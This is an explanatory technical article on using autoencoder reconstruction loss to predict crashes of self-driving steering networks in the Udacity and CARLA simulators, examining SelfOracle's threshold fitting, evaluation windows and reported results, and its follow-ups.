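# Autoencoder reconstruction loss as a predictor of self-driving misbehaviour in simulation

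## How a reconstruction-loss monitor works and how a simulator tests it

A reconstruction-loss monitor runs alongside a self-driving system and raises an alarm when the camera image differs too much from the system's training images. It measures the difference with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary driving tends to rebuild ordinary images well and strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error may mean the car is about to crash or leave the road. Researchers have mostly tested the idea in driving simulators, although they have also trained such a network on data from a full-size car.

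### How a network learns to keep its lane

Many of the driving systems in these tests take a frame from a front camera and output only a steering angle. They learn this by copying a human driver, a method called behavioural cloning. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described a widely used example, NVIDIA's DAVE-2. Three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while a computer logged the driver's steering. Each training example paired one frame with the steering command at that moment, and training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the mean squared difference between its command and the human's.

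A good driver rarely drifts towards the verge, so a network trained only on good driving never learns how to recover. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added shifted and rotated views of the road, taken from side cameras or made by warping the image, and labelled each with the steering that would return the car to its correct position within two seconds. By March 2016 they had collected about 72 hours of driving in clear, foggy, snowy and rainy weather. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

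DAVE-2 was not explicitly trained to detect road edges; it learned useful features from the steering signal alone. This saves engineers from specifying the features, but leaves them without a list of what the network relies on, and so of what would make it fail. If they test the car in fog and it fails, they can add foggy frames and train again, but they cannot do this for conditions they have not thought of. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) observe that such conditions are unknown by definition, since designers who knew of them would have used them to train a better network. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, likewise call training sets necessarily incomplete and warn that they may contain too few of the cases that matter most for safety.

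It is also hard to tell whether a single steering output is wrong. The best angle for a new scene is usually unknown, and a small error may disappear in the next frame or build up with others until the car leaves the road. Stocco and colleagues therefore define a misbehaviour at the level of the whole vehicle, as a collision or a departure from the road.

### The autoencoder and its variational form

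An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers called the code $z$, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image $x'$. A colour image of 66 by 200 pixels, the size that Stocco and colleagues gave their driving networks, holds 39,600 numbers. The code has to be much shorter than the image, so the encoder cannot copy every number and must rely on regularities in the images, such as the grey road in the lower half of the frame. Training needs no human labels because the input is also the desired output.

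To build a monitor, engineers train the autoencoder on nominal frames, which are images from the conditions the driving system was prepared for, such as a sunny track. A decoder trained only on sunny tracks tends to produce something like a sunny track even when the camera shows heavy rain.

Several of the monitors use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, usually a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number in the code. The network draws a random code from that distribution and decodes the draw. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

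$$L(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] + D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution that the encoder outputs for the image, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability of the original image given the code. The left-hand term is small when the decoder can recover the image. If the decoder's errors are modelled as Gaussian noise with fixed variance, minimising this term is equivalent to minimising the squared pixel error.

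The right-hand term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output distribution is from a fixed reference $p(z)$, normally a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For one number in the code it equals $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1)$, which is 0 when the output matches the reference exactly and 2 when the mean is 2 and the spread is still 1. Without this penalty, the encoder could give every training image its own tiny region, far from the others. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella say the penalty keeps similar inputs from ending up in distant parts of the code space.

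### From pixel error to alarm

Once the car is driving, the usual score is the reconstruction loss alone. For an image of width $W$, height $H$ and $C$ colour channels, Stocco and colleagues compute it as the mean squared difference over all pixels:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\left(x_{c,i,j} - x'_{c,i,j}\right)^2$$

A made-up greyscale image of four pixels illustrates how the monitor works. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the image has two pixels of dark road and two of bright verge. In the unfamiliar image, snow covers the road, but the decoder still reconstructs the road as fairly dark.

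| | Road | Road | Verge | Verge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | |
| Its copy | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.00125 |
| Snowy image | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | |
| Its copy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.105 |

For the familiar image, the squared differences are 0.0025, 0, 0.0025 and 0, which average 0.00125. For the snowy image, they are 0.25, 0.16, 0 and 0.01, which average 0.105, or 84 times as much. Any threshold between the two averages would separate the images.

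With real images the two groups overlap, and engineers have to set the threshold from nominal frames only, because they have no failures to calibrate on. Stocco and Tonella mention two common choices, the largest loss on nominal frames or a high percentile such as the 95th. With the 95th percentile, one nominal frame in twenty exceeds the threshold by construction, which at ten frames a second would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. SelfOracle, Stocco and colleagues' monitor, therefore averages the loss over several recent frames before comparing it with the threshold.

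### The two assumptions behind the alarm

A high loss can predict a crash only if the autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images badly and the driving network fails on those same images, and neither is guaranteed.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, challenged the claim that autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar inputs poorly. They began with a linear autoencoder. If its code has two numbers, it perfectly reproduces every point on a plane that extends infinitely beyond the training data, so an input can be arbitrarily far from that data and still have zero loss. They then trained a nonlinear autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched its code space for similar failures. They found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a loss of 0.014, while the lowest loss on any training image was 8.47.

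It is less clear how much this should worry a car maker. Bouman and Heskes searched for the bad image and generated it with the decoder itself, so their result doesn't show how often a camera on a road would encounter one. Whether the fault appeared also depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and a designer who has only nominal data cannot tell whether a particular autoencoder has it.

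Making the code too short causes its own errors. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite ways reconstruction error can go wrong. A network with too much freedom can rebuild inputs between or beyond the normal examples, while a network with too little drops details that only some normal examples have, so that normal inputs score high. Stocco and Tonella report the same trade-off for driving images, where a large code risks missed failures and a small one risks false alarms.

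The link between unfamiliarity and failure is also weak, because the autoencoder and the driving network are separate networks and won't necessarily do badly on the same images. The pixel formula gives a square of sky the same weight as a square of road, although the driving network may not use the sky at all. Stocco and Tonella note that the driving network sometimes handles a scene that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, which causes a false alarm. They also note that the autoencoder sometimes reconstructs a scene well when the driving network fails on it, so no alarm is raised. A car can also run wide on a sunny bend that looks just like the training data.

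If the autoencoder does rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, four outcomes are possible:

| | The car drives safely | The car crashes or leaves the road |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image, no alarm | Correct silence | Error: missed failure |
| Unfamiliar image, alarm | Error: alarm without failure under shift | Correct warning, if it comes early enough |

"Shift" is short for distribution shift, any change that makes the images differ from the training images, whether or not the car then fails. The autoencoder can cause two more errors. It may rebuild an unfamiliar image well just before a crash, which is again a missed failure, or rebuild a familiar one badly during ordinary driving, which is a nominal false alarm.

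Whether the lower left-hand cell is an error depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Cai and Koutsoukos set out to detect inputs unlike the training data, and for that purpose an alarm in unfamiliar rain is correct even if the car drives on without trouble. Stocco and colleagues want to predict crashes, so they count the same alarm as false. False alarm rates from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

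### Why simulators, and which ones

Testing a monitor requires examples of driving failures, and recorded driving contains hardly any. Stocco and colleagues could not use the public image collections released by Udacity, an online education company, because they contain no crashes or cars leaving the road. Staging crashes with real vehicles is expensive, and some scenes, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. In a simulator, the car can crash hundreds of times, and the experimenter can drive the same bend in sunshine and then in fog, which comes close to isolating the effect of the weather.

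Udacity built its simulator so that students could clone driving behaviour with a neural network, according to Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017), and released the source code in February 2017. The simulator runs on the Unity game engine. In training mode a person steers while the program records images and steering angles, and in autonomous mode a network steers. Stocco and colleagues added a third track to the original two, and the three are now called Lake, Jungle and Mountain. Each is a closed loop with only one car on it.

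The original simulator had no bad weather, so Stocco and colleagues added rain, fog and snow. The rain ranges from 100 to 10,000 particles a second, with similar scales for fog and snow, and a simulated day can pass in 60 seconds. They also wrote a detector that records exactly when the car hits an object or leaves the track, after which the program places the car at the next waypoint. The car drives alone on a looped track, so these tests don't show how well a monitor works around pedestrians.

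The CARLA simulator is closer to a city. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) presented it as an open-source research simulator on another game engine, Unreal Engine 4, with two small towns, moving cars and pedestrians, and 18 combinations of weather and light. A researcher's program sends steering and braking commands, receives camera images, and can change the weather or the density of traffic. CARLA also reports collisions and how much of the car overlaps the pavement or the wrong lane, so nobody has to label failures by hand. Cai and Koutsoukos made their unfamiliar images by turning up CARLA's precipitation setting. CARLA's current documentation describes a version 1.0 on Unreal Engine 5.8, and *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced a tool that restyles the weather and lighting of simulator output from a text prompt.

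### Measuring the warning

Suppose fog starts at second 10 of a drive, the monitor raises its alarm at second 13, and the car leaves the road at second 20. The detection delay, from the start of the shift to the alarm, is 3 seconds. The warning time, from the alarm to the misbehaviour, is 7 seconds. A short delay does not guarantee a long warning. If the car had left the road 1.5 seconds after the fog started, a delay of 1 second would have given only half a second of warning.

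A warning half a second ahead is little use to a human who has to take the wheel, so evaluations often set aside a reaction period before each misbehaviour, in which an alarm no longer counts as a prediction. Stocco and colleagues set this period at 50 frames, a little over four seconds, and looked for an alarm in the 30 frames before it. They also ignored the 60 frames after a crash, while the car was getting back on course.

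After such a division each window of driving falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a window before a failure with an alarm in it, and a false negative (FN) is one without. A false positive (FP) is a safe window with an alarm, and a true negative (TN) is a safe window without. The main rates are

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

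The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of failures preceded by an alarm. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe windows with an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms followed by a failure. TPR alone is not enough to judge a monitor, because one that sounded constantly would have a perfect TPR.

Some studies add the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Others report the area under a curve across all thresholds, so they don't have to choose one. AUC-ROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, and random guessing scores 0.5. AUC-PRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and random guessing scores the share of windows that precede a failure. Stocco and colleagues include AUC-PRC because AUC-ROC can be misleadingly high when failures are rare.

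In a hypothetical set of 10,000 windows, 100 precede a failure. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% would raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones in the 9,900 safe windows. Its precision would be 80 out of 575, or 14%, so about six in seven alarms would be false even though the FPR is only 5%. If 2,000 of the windows preceded a failure instead, the same monitor would raise 1,600 correct alarms and 400 false ones, for a precision of 80%.

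Experimenters partly control how often a car fails in a simulator, since heavier rain causes more crashes. A working car on real roads will fail far less often. If it failed in one of every 100,000 three-second windows, or about once in 83 hours of driving, the same two rates would produce about 5,000 false alarms for each failure, or roughly one a minute.

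## SelfOracle on the Udacity simulator

Stocco and colleagues presented SelfOracle at a software engineering conference in 2020 and reported that it could predict 77% of misbehaviours up to six seconds ahead. The 77% is the share of misbehaviours that had an alarm within a fixed window of frames before them. The six seconds come from a separate analysis, which did not record when each alarm went off.

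SelfOracle reads only images from the car's centre camera, so engineers can add it to any driving network without changing the network. *MarMot* (2023), a comparison of several monitors using images from a small physical rover, points out that SelfOracle should detect unusual surroundings but cannot detect a fault inside the network until the resulting crash or road departure shows up in the image.

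### Choosing a threshold from ordinary driving

After training the autoencoder, Stocco and colleagues compute its reconstruction loss on each nominal training frame. They then choose $\epsilon$, the share of nominal frames they will accept above the threshold, and set the threshold at the loss that only that share exceeds.

SelfOracle fits a smooth curve to the losses from nominal driving and takes the threshold from that curve. Sorting the losses and reading off a percentile would be unreliable for strict thresholds, because very high losses are rare in nominal driving. Beyond the largest loss in the recording, the estimated false alarm rate would be exactly zero, although a longer recording would probably contain a few higher values. The fitted curve avoids this because its tail never quite reaches zero.

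The curve is a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers and has a longer tail on the right. Its density for a loss $e$ is

$$f(e) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\, e^{\alpha-1} \exp(-\beta e)$$

where $\alpha$ is the shape, $\beta$ is the rate and $\Gamma$ is the Gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. The mean is $\alpha/\beta$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\alpha}/\beta$.

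Stocco and colleagues fit the two parameters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded losses most probable. Write $\bar{e}$ for the average loss and $\overline{\ln e}$ for the average of its logarithm. The quantity to maximise, averaged over frames, is

$$(\alpha-1)\,\overline{\ln e} - \ln\Gamma(\alpha) + \alpha\ln\beta - \beta\bar{e}$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $\beta = \alpha/\bar{e}$. (Stocco and colleagues print $\bar{e}/\alpha$, which is the scale, the reciprocal of the rate in their density.) Substituting this into the other derivative leaves an equation in the shape alone,

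$$\ln\alpha - \psi(\alpha) = \ln\bar{e} - \overline{\ln e}$$

where $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. The equation has no closed solution, but Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step, solves it quickly.

For a VAE on the DAVE-2 data, the fit gave a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. The average nominal loss is then 15/392, or 0.038, with a standard deviation of 0.010. To find the threshold for $\epsilon = 1\%$, a reader can use a standard statistical table, because $2\beta e$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2\alpha$, here 30, degrees of freedom. The 99th percentile of that distribution is 50.9, so

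$$\theta = \frac{50.9}{2 \times 392} \approx 0.065$$

For $\epsilon = 5\%$ the percentile is 43.8 and the threshold is 0.056. Raising the threshold by about 16% therefore cuts the expected share of nominal frames above it by a factor of five.

These values apply only to one autoencoder and one set of images, so anyone who retrains the autoencoder has to fit the curve again. In an August 2019 technical report on the same work, Stocco and colleagues illustrate an alarm with a threshold of 0.025 and example losses of 0.0137, 0.0267 and 0.0588. The average nominal loss in the worked example would exceed that threshold, so the threshold and the worked example must come from different fits.

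Stocco and colleagues justify the Gamma distribution by assuming that each pixel's error follows a normal distribution with its own variance, which makes the sum of the squared errors approximately Gamma. The fitted shape of 15 suggests that this is too simple. If the 39,600 values in an image had independent errors of equal variance, the shape would be 19,800 and the loss would typically vary by less than 1% from frame to frame. A shape of 15 corresponds to only 30 such errors and a variation of 26%. Presumably the errors of neighbouring pixels are correlated, and some stretches of road are harder to reconstruct than others.

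The Gamma curve is therefore better treated as a convenient fit and judged by how well it matches the recorded losses in the tail. The technical report includes a plot of observed losses against those expected under the fitted curve. The observed axis extends to about 0.12 and the expected axis to about 0.08, which suggests that very high losses are more common in nominal driving than the curve implies. Under a Gamma distribution with shape 15 and rate 392, a loss of 0.12 should practically never occur.

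### Averaging over recent frames

A single odd frame rarely affects the car, so Stocco and colleagues smooth the losses with an autoregressive filter, a formula that combines the current value with earlier ones. They use the simplest version, the average of the last $k$ frames:

$$y_t = \frac{1}{k}\left(e_t + e_{t-1} + \dots + e_{t-k+1}\right)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $y_t$ reaches the threshold.

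Suppose $k$ is 5 and the threshold is 0.065. Five frames with losses of 0.038, 0.037, 0.120, 0.040 and 0.035 average 0.054, so the peak in the middle doesn't trigger an alarm. However, smoothing delays the alarm when the loss rises steadily. If six frames have losses of 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09, the fourth is above the threshold, but the five-frame average doesn't pass it until the sixth. At ten frames a second, the delay is 0.2 seconds.

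Stocco and colleagues found that their results depended little on $k$ between 4 and 15 frames.

### Seventy-two simulated drives

Each car used one of three publicly available driving networks. DAVE-2 and Epoch are fairly small image networks, while Chauffeur chooses a steering angle using features from the previous 100 frames. Stocco and colleagues drove ten laps of each of the Lake, Jungle and Mountain tracks themselves, covering both directions, and then trained all three networks on those tracks.

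Stocco and colleagues had 124,638 training images from the simulator's three cameras, which record simultaneously. In an October 2019 preprint, they count 41,546 images from the centre camera, or about an hour of driving at 10 to 13 frames a second. They flipped, shifted, shadowed or changed the brightness of 60% of the images when training both the driving networks and the autoencoders. This probably made both somewhat more tolerant of changes in light.

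For the tests, each network drove two laps of each track in eight conditions:

- the sunny training conditions;
- a day and night cycle, rain, snow or fog alone;
- the day and night cycle combined with rain, snow or fog.

Three networks each drove on three tracks under eight conditions, giving 72 simulations, nine nominal and 63 shifted. The recordings contain 778,592 images, of which 122,432 come from the nominal runs.

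The weather and light changed throughout the shifted runs. Rain, snow and fog cycled between their weakest and strongest settings every 60 seconds, the length of a simulated day. Because the tracks were short and the cars drove at no more than 30 miles an hour, the cars met the same piece of road in different conditions. The bridge on the Lake track, for example, appeared at dawn, by day, at sunset and at night, and in both the lightest and heaviest rain.

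Stocco and colleagues trained the driving networks until they could complete several laps in normal conditions without crashing or leaving the road. This makes it easy to attribute the later failures to weather or darkness. It also means that every failure they scored happened in changed conditions, so the experiment can't show whether SelfOracle would detect that a car was about to leave a familiar, sunny road.

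The monitor ran on the recordings afterwards, so no alarm slowed a car or handed control to a person. The study therefore tests whether alarms precede failures, but not whether they would have prevented any.

### Which alarms count as predictions

Stocco and colleagues call the 30 frames before each 50-frame reaction period an anomalous window. They ignore the 60 frames after a failure, which they call the healing period. They divide the remaining driving into normal windows, also 30 frames (about three seconds) long, and count any alarm in these as a false positive.

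Take a car that fails at frame 700 and again at frame 1,000:

| Frames | Label | How an alarm counts |
|---|---|---|
| 701–760 | Healing period | Not at all |
| 761–769 | Too short for a window | Not at all |
| 770–919 | Five normal windows | False positive |
| 920–949 | Anomalous window | True positive |
| 950–999 | Reaction period | Not at all |

If the monitor first raises an alarm at frame 960, a failure at frame 1000 counts as missed, because 40 frames leave too little time to react. Under this demanding rule, every correct prediction came at least 50 frames, or roughly four to five seconds, before the failure.

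The scheme treats early alarms less fairly. An alarm at frame 910 counts as false even though the car crashes 90 frames later, so some of the false positives in the results may have been warnings that came too early to count as correct.

The rules also exclude any failure that comes fewer than 140 frames after the previous one, because the healing period, the anomalous window and the reaction period have to fit between them. Stocco and colleagues recorded 765 failures but scored only 526 anomalous windows for the VAE, so the 77% applies only to those 526 and leaves out the other 239 failures (31%). Many of the excluded failures probably came from the harshest weather, where a car might crash again soon after the simulator put it back on the road.

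### Five reconstructors and one rival

SelfOracle can use any network that reproduces an image, and Stocco and colleagues tried five:

- a simple autoencoder (SAE) with one hidden layer;
- a deep autoencoder (DAE) with five fully connected layers;
- a convolutional autoencoder (CAE), which processes small patches of the image with shared filters;
- a VAE;
- a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which predicts the current frame from the preceding ones.

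Stocco and colleagues compared these with the input check in DeepRoad, a framework for testing driving networks. DeepRoad passes an image through VGG19, a network trained to classify photographs, and compresses the resulting features to three numbers. It measures how far those numbers lie from those of the training images. DeepRoad's code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version and applied the same threshold procedure to its distances.

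The results below combine all three driving networks, with the threshold set for $\epsilon = 5\%$, except for AUC-PRC, which covers all thresholds.

| Method | AUC-PRC | Failures predicted | False positives under shift | Nominal false positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.320 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 0.283 |
| SAE | 0.312 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 0.298 |
| DAE | 0.301 | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 0.302 |
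| LSTM | 0.329 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.315 |
| CAE | 0.255 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.194 |
| DeepRoad | 0.159 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.121 |

With $\epsilon = 1\%$, the VAE predicted 56% of the failures. Its false positive rate fell to 5.2% under shift and 0.2% in nominal driving, and its precision rose slightly to 0.322. The SAE did a little better at this setting, predicting 60% of failures with a precision of 0.344. The variational design therefore brought little benefit over a network with a single hidden layer.

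The LSTM had the highest AUC-PRC but predicted fewer than one failure in ten. Its scores ranked the windows well, but the threshold was too high to catch most failures. It raised no nominal false alarms at either setting, and a lower threshold might have made it competitive. But an engineer with no recorded failures would have had little reason to lower the threshold, because the procedure for setting it uses only nominal frames.

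The CAE missed 507 of the 526 failures at the 5% setting and all of them at 1%. Yet *MarMot* found it the best of the four autoencoders on images from the physical rover. The autoencoders' ranking in the Udacity simulator may therefore not hold for other cameras and roads.

Stocco and colleagues conclude that SelfOracle beats DeepRoad on every measure. The VAE predicted more than twice as many failures as DeepRoad at a similar false positive rate. The autoencoders took about 3 milliseconds per image, compared with 45 for DeepRoad. DeepRoad compares each new image with stored training images, so it slows down as the training set grows. Stocco and colleagues gave it only 3,000 randomly chosen images, which was five times as many as DeepRoad's developers had used but 2.4% of the training images available.

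In the comparison, reconstruction loss outperformed Stocco and colleagues' implementation of one particular measure of unfamiliarity. SelfOracle has since become the baseline, and it performed worse than monitors that use information from inside the driving network in studies such as *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024).

### Alarms on a sunny track

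An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a nominal false positive rate of 4.6% produces about 55 false alarms an hour, or one every 65 seconds. At the stricter setting, a rate of 0.2% produces about 2.4 an hour.

These figures assume ten frames a second and one alarm per flagged window. At 13 frames a second, a window lasts 2.3 seconds and the rates rise to about 72 and 3.1 alarms an hour. The figures also assume that ordinary driving resembles the training images as closely as the nominal runs did. Those runs used the same three tracks and sunny weather as the training images, so driving on a new road would probably set off more alarms.

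The lower rate also rests on very few events. The 122,432 nominal frames make at most about 4,080 separate windows, and 0.2% of that is eight. (Stocco and colleagues mention 23,728 normal windows for the LSTM, which would not fit into the nominal frames without overlapping, so the true count is uncertain.)

The 5% target is a share of single frames, while the 4.6% result is a share of windows, each with 30 chances for an alarm. Stocco and colleagues nevertheless take the agreement between the two as evidence that the Gamma curve fits. If frames were independent and not averaged, a 5% chance of an alarm per frame would produce an alarm in 79% of windows. The actual rate is much lower because neighbouring frames look alike and averaging removes isolated peaks. These effects happened to bring the rate close to the target at the 5% setting, but at the 1% setting the rate was a fifth of the target.

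Stocco and colleagues mention false alarm targets as strict as one frame in 1,000 or 10,000 in their method. But their results show that with targets below 1%, both the false positive rate and the true positive rate fall close to zero, which makes the monitor useless. So 2.4 false alarms an hour is close to the lowest rate at which SelfOracle still predicted failures.

The trade-off looked better in the October 2019 preprint, where Stocco and colleagues reported the 77% with a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, although their table gives 4.6% for that setting. They left the 1% figure out of the published introduction.

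### Alarms in bad weather

In the shifted runs at the 5% setting, the VAE raised 405 alarms in anomalous windows and 1,027 in normal ones, so about seven in ten alarms were not followed by a failure in the labelled stretch. The stricter setting hardly helped, with 294 correct alarms and 619 false ones (68%). Stocco and colleagues explain that light rain or early dusk looks unlike the training images but is often too mild to make the car fail. Stocco and Tonella later tried to reduce these false alarms by retraining the autoencoder.

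The results look much better in a poster abstract by Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020), *Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Autoencoders*. It reports that the VAE predicted 589 of 765 misbehaviours with "84/765 false alarms". They appear to have multiplied 765 by 77% and by 11%. But the 11% is the false positive rate, which is a share of safe windows, not of failures, so multiplying it by the number of failures doesn't give the number of false alarms. The abstract's figures imply that nearly nine in ten alarms were correct, while the counts in the full paper give fewer than three in ten.

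Even 1,027 understates how much of the time the alarm was on, because Stocco and colleagues leave out false positives that directly follow the first alarm. They assume that the first alarm starts a recovery procedure. Leaving these out reduces the number of normal windows. The CAE at the 1% setting raised no alarms, so it kept all 16,242 normal windows, while the VAE at the 5% setting had only 8,649.

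If the missing 7,593 windows are all repeated false alarms, the VAE's alarm was on in 53% of the safe windows under shift, not 11.9%. The average unbroken run of false alarms would have lasted more than eight windows, or about 25 seconds, which is plausible for weather that rises and falls on a 60-second loop.

| VAE under shift | $\epsilon = 5\%$ | $\epsilon = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous windows with an alarm | 77% | 56% |
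| Safe windows with an alarm, repeats left out | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Safe windows with an alarm, repeats included (estimate) | 53% | 31% |

Leaving out repeat alarms is reasonable for estimating how often a driver would have to take over, but misleading for judging how well the score separates dangerous moments from safe ones, because a window before a failure counts as a success even when the alarm has already been on for half a minute. On the estimated figures, alarms were still more common before failures than at other times, but only by 77% to 53%.

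Stocco and colleagues report an AUC-ROC of 0.924 for the VAE, but a curve that passes through those two rates can't have an area above 0.88. Either they also left the repeats out of the AUC calculation, or some of the windows are missing for another reason.

### Where the six seconds come from

To test how early SelfOracle could predict a failure, Stocco and colleagues lengthened the reaction period, which moved the anomalous window further back from the failure, and recalculated the AUC-PRC for each length. To their surprise, the score declined only slightly, even at 60 frames, or about six seconds.

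The AUC-PRC shows only that windows about six seconds before a failure still tended to score higher than normal windows. It doesn't measure warning time, which would require the frame of each first alarm. The alarm might have started about six seconds before the failure, or 20 seconds before that, during a shower that the car was handling well. In the poster abstract, Stocco and colleagues write that all configurations predict a failure "on average" up to 60 frames ahead, but they report no alarm times from which to calculate an average.

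The areas under the curve are also modest. The VAE's area was 0.320 with the standard reaction period, compared with 1 for a perfect monitor and about 0.03 for random guessing (0.06 after removing the repeats). The VAE therefore predicts misbehaviour better than chance, but not well enough for reliable warnings.

Stocco and colleagues suggest that the curve is flat because the tracks always contained a fairly high degree of unusual features and the weather intensified smoothly by design. They therefore advise readers to treat the result with care. Six seconds is a tenth of the 60-second loop, so if a car crashes in the heaviest rain, it was probably already raining hard six seconds earlier, and the reconstruction loss would already have been high. Measuring rainfall alone would show much the same pattern, without any information about the car's steering.

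Comparing the three driving networks gives a rough check on how closely the alarms correspond to failures, because Chauffeur failed much less often than the others on the same tracks and in the same kinds of weather.

| Driving network | Scored failures | Share of windows that precede a failure | Safe windows with a VAE alarm, repeats included (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 196 | 4.4% | 54% |
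| Epoch | 209 | 5.3% | 48% |
| Chauffeur | 121 | 1.4% | 55% |

Chauffeur's failure rate was about a third of DAVE-2's, but the VAE seems to have raised alarms about equally often for both, as expected of a monitor whose only input is the images. Its alarms depended mainly on the conditions. The share that were correct depended largely on how well the car drove in those conditions, which explains why precision was lowest for Chauffeur, at 0.200 against 0.329 for DAVE-2.

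### Separating failure from weather

To find out whether reconstruction loss predicts failures or only detects bad weather, an experimenter would have to hold the weather constant. The car could drive many laps with the rain fixed at, say, 5,000 particles a second, provided that it left the road at a given bend on some laps and got through on others. The experimenter would then compare the losses 50 to 80 frames before each failure with the losses on the same stretch during the successful laps.

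If the two sets of losses looked alike, SelfOracle would be detecting rain. Higher losses before failures would contain some information about the car itself. This is possible because the camera on a car drifting towards the verge records the road from an angle that is rare in the training images.

A simpler test would replace the autoencoder with the simulator's own weather settings. It would score the same windows by the number of rain particles and the time of day, and calculate precision and recall in the same way. The autoencoder would have to outperform this baseline to show that reconstructing the image improves prediction. Stocco and colleagues compared SelfOracle only with DeepRoad, which also measures how unfamiliar an image looks.

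Neither test would establish the warning time. That would require new drives in which the bad weather begins suddenly at a known frame, so that the experimenter could record when the alarm and the failure follow and include failures that come before any alarm. The rain gauge comparison might not need new drives, because Stocco and colleagues have released the study's reproduction files under an open licence, and the weather followed a fixed 60-second loop that other researchers may be able to reconstruct from the recordings.

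## Two follow-ups on the Udacity simulator: retraining on false alarms and slowing the car

Most of SelfOracle's alarms in bad weather were false, and none of them affected the car. Stocco and Tonella tried to reduce the false alarms by retraining the autoencoder on the frames that had triggered them. In *DeepGuard*, Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021) connected a similar monitor to the car's speed and brake controls. Both studies used the version of the Udacity simulator that Stocco and colleagues had built.

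### Why ordinary frames set off the alarm

Stocco and Tonella blame the false alarms in sunny driving mainly on scenes that are rare in the training images. An autoencoder learns by reducing its average loss, so rare scenes have little influence on what it learns.

Suppose 980 of 1,000 training frames show plain road and 20 show a bridge. Lowering the loss by 0.001 on every road frame reduces the total by 0.98, while lowering it by 0.04 on every bridge frame reduces the total by 0.80. Training therefore favours a tiny improvement in reconstructing the road over a much larger one in reconstructing the bridge. As a result, the monitor raises an alarm at the bridge on every lap, even though the driving network may cross it without trouble.

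SelfOracle's VAE compressed each image into a code of two numbers, which Stocco and Tonella consider too few to represent the meaningful differences between scenes. A longer code should cause fewer false alarms but risks missing more failures. They tested codes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers.

Rarity explains which frames exceed the threshold better than it explains how many do. Stocco and Tonella set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the losses in ordinary driving, so about one frame in twenty exceeds it, however good the autoencoder is. That is 135 frames in a drive of 2,700, the length they use in an example. Before retraining, the eight versions of their monitor averaged between 129 and 162 false-alarm frames per track, with no clear trend as the latent code got longer.

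They also don't report how often each kind of scene occurs in the training images. Some of the troublesome frames may be common but hard to reconstruct, for example because they contain a lot of fine detail. Extra training would help with both rare and common frames, so the success of retraining doesn't confirm that rarity was the cause.

### Finding and reweighting the false alarms

To recognise false alarms without a human reviewing the images, the program checks how well the car is driving whenever the loss exceeds the threshold. If the car is driving well, the program stores the frame as a likely false alarm.

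Stocco and Tonella tried two measures of good driving. The simpler is the car's distance from the centre of the road, with a limit of 1.5 metres on the Lake and Mountain tracks and 0.5 metres on the narrower Jungle track. The simulator can calculate this distance because each track has invisible waypoints along the ideal path. A real car would have to estimate its position with cameras or other sensors.

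The alternative is to use the driving network's own uncertainty. The program passes the same image through the network 128 times, randomly switching off different units each time, and measures how much the steering angles vary. If they barely vary, the program treats the uncertainty as low.

The autoencoder then trains again, with a weight $w_i$ on each frame:

$$L_w = \sum_i w_i\, d(x_i, x'_i)$$

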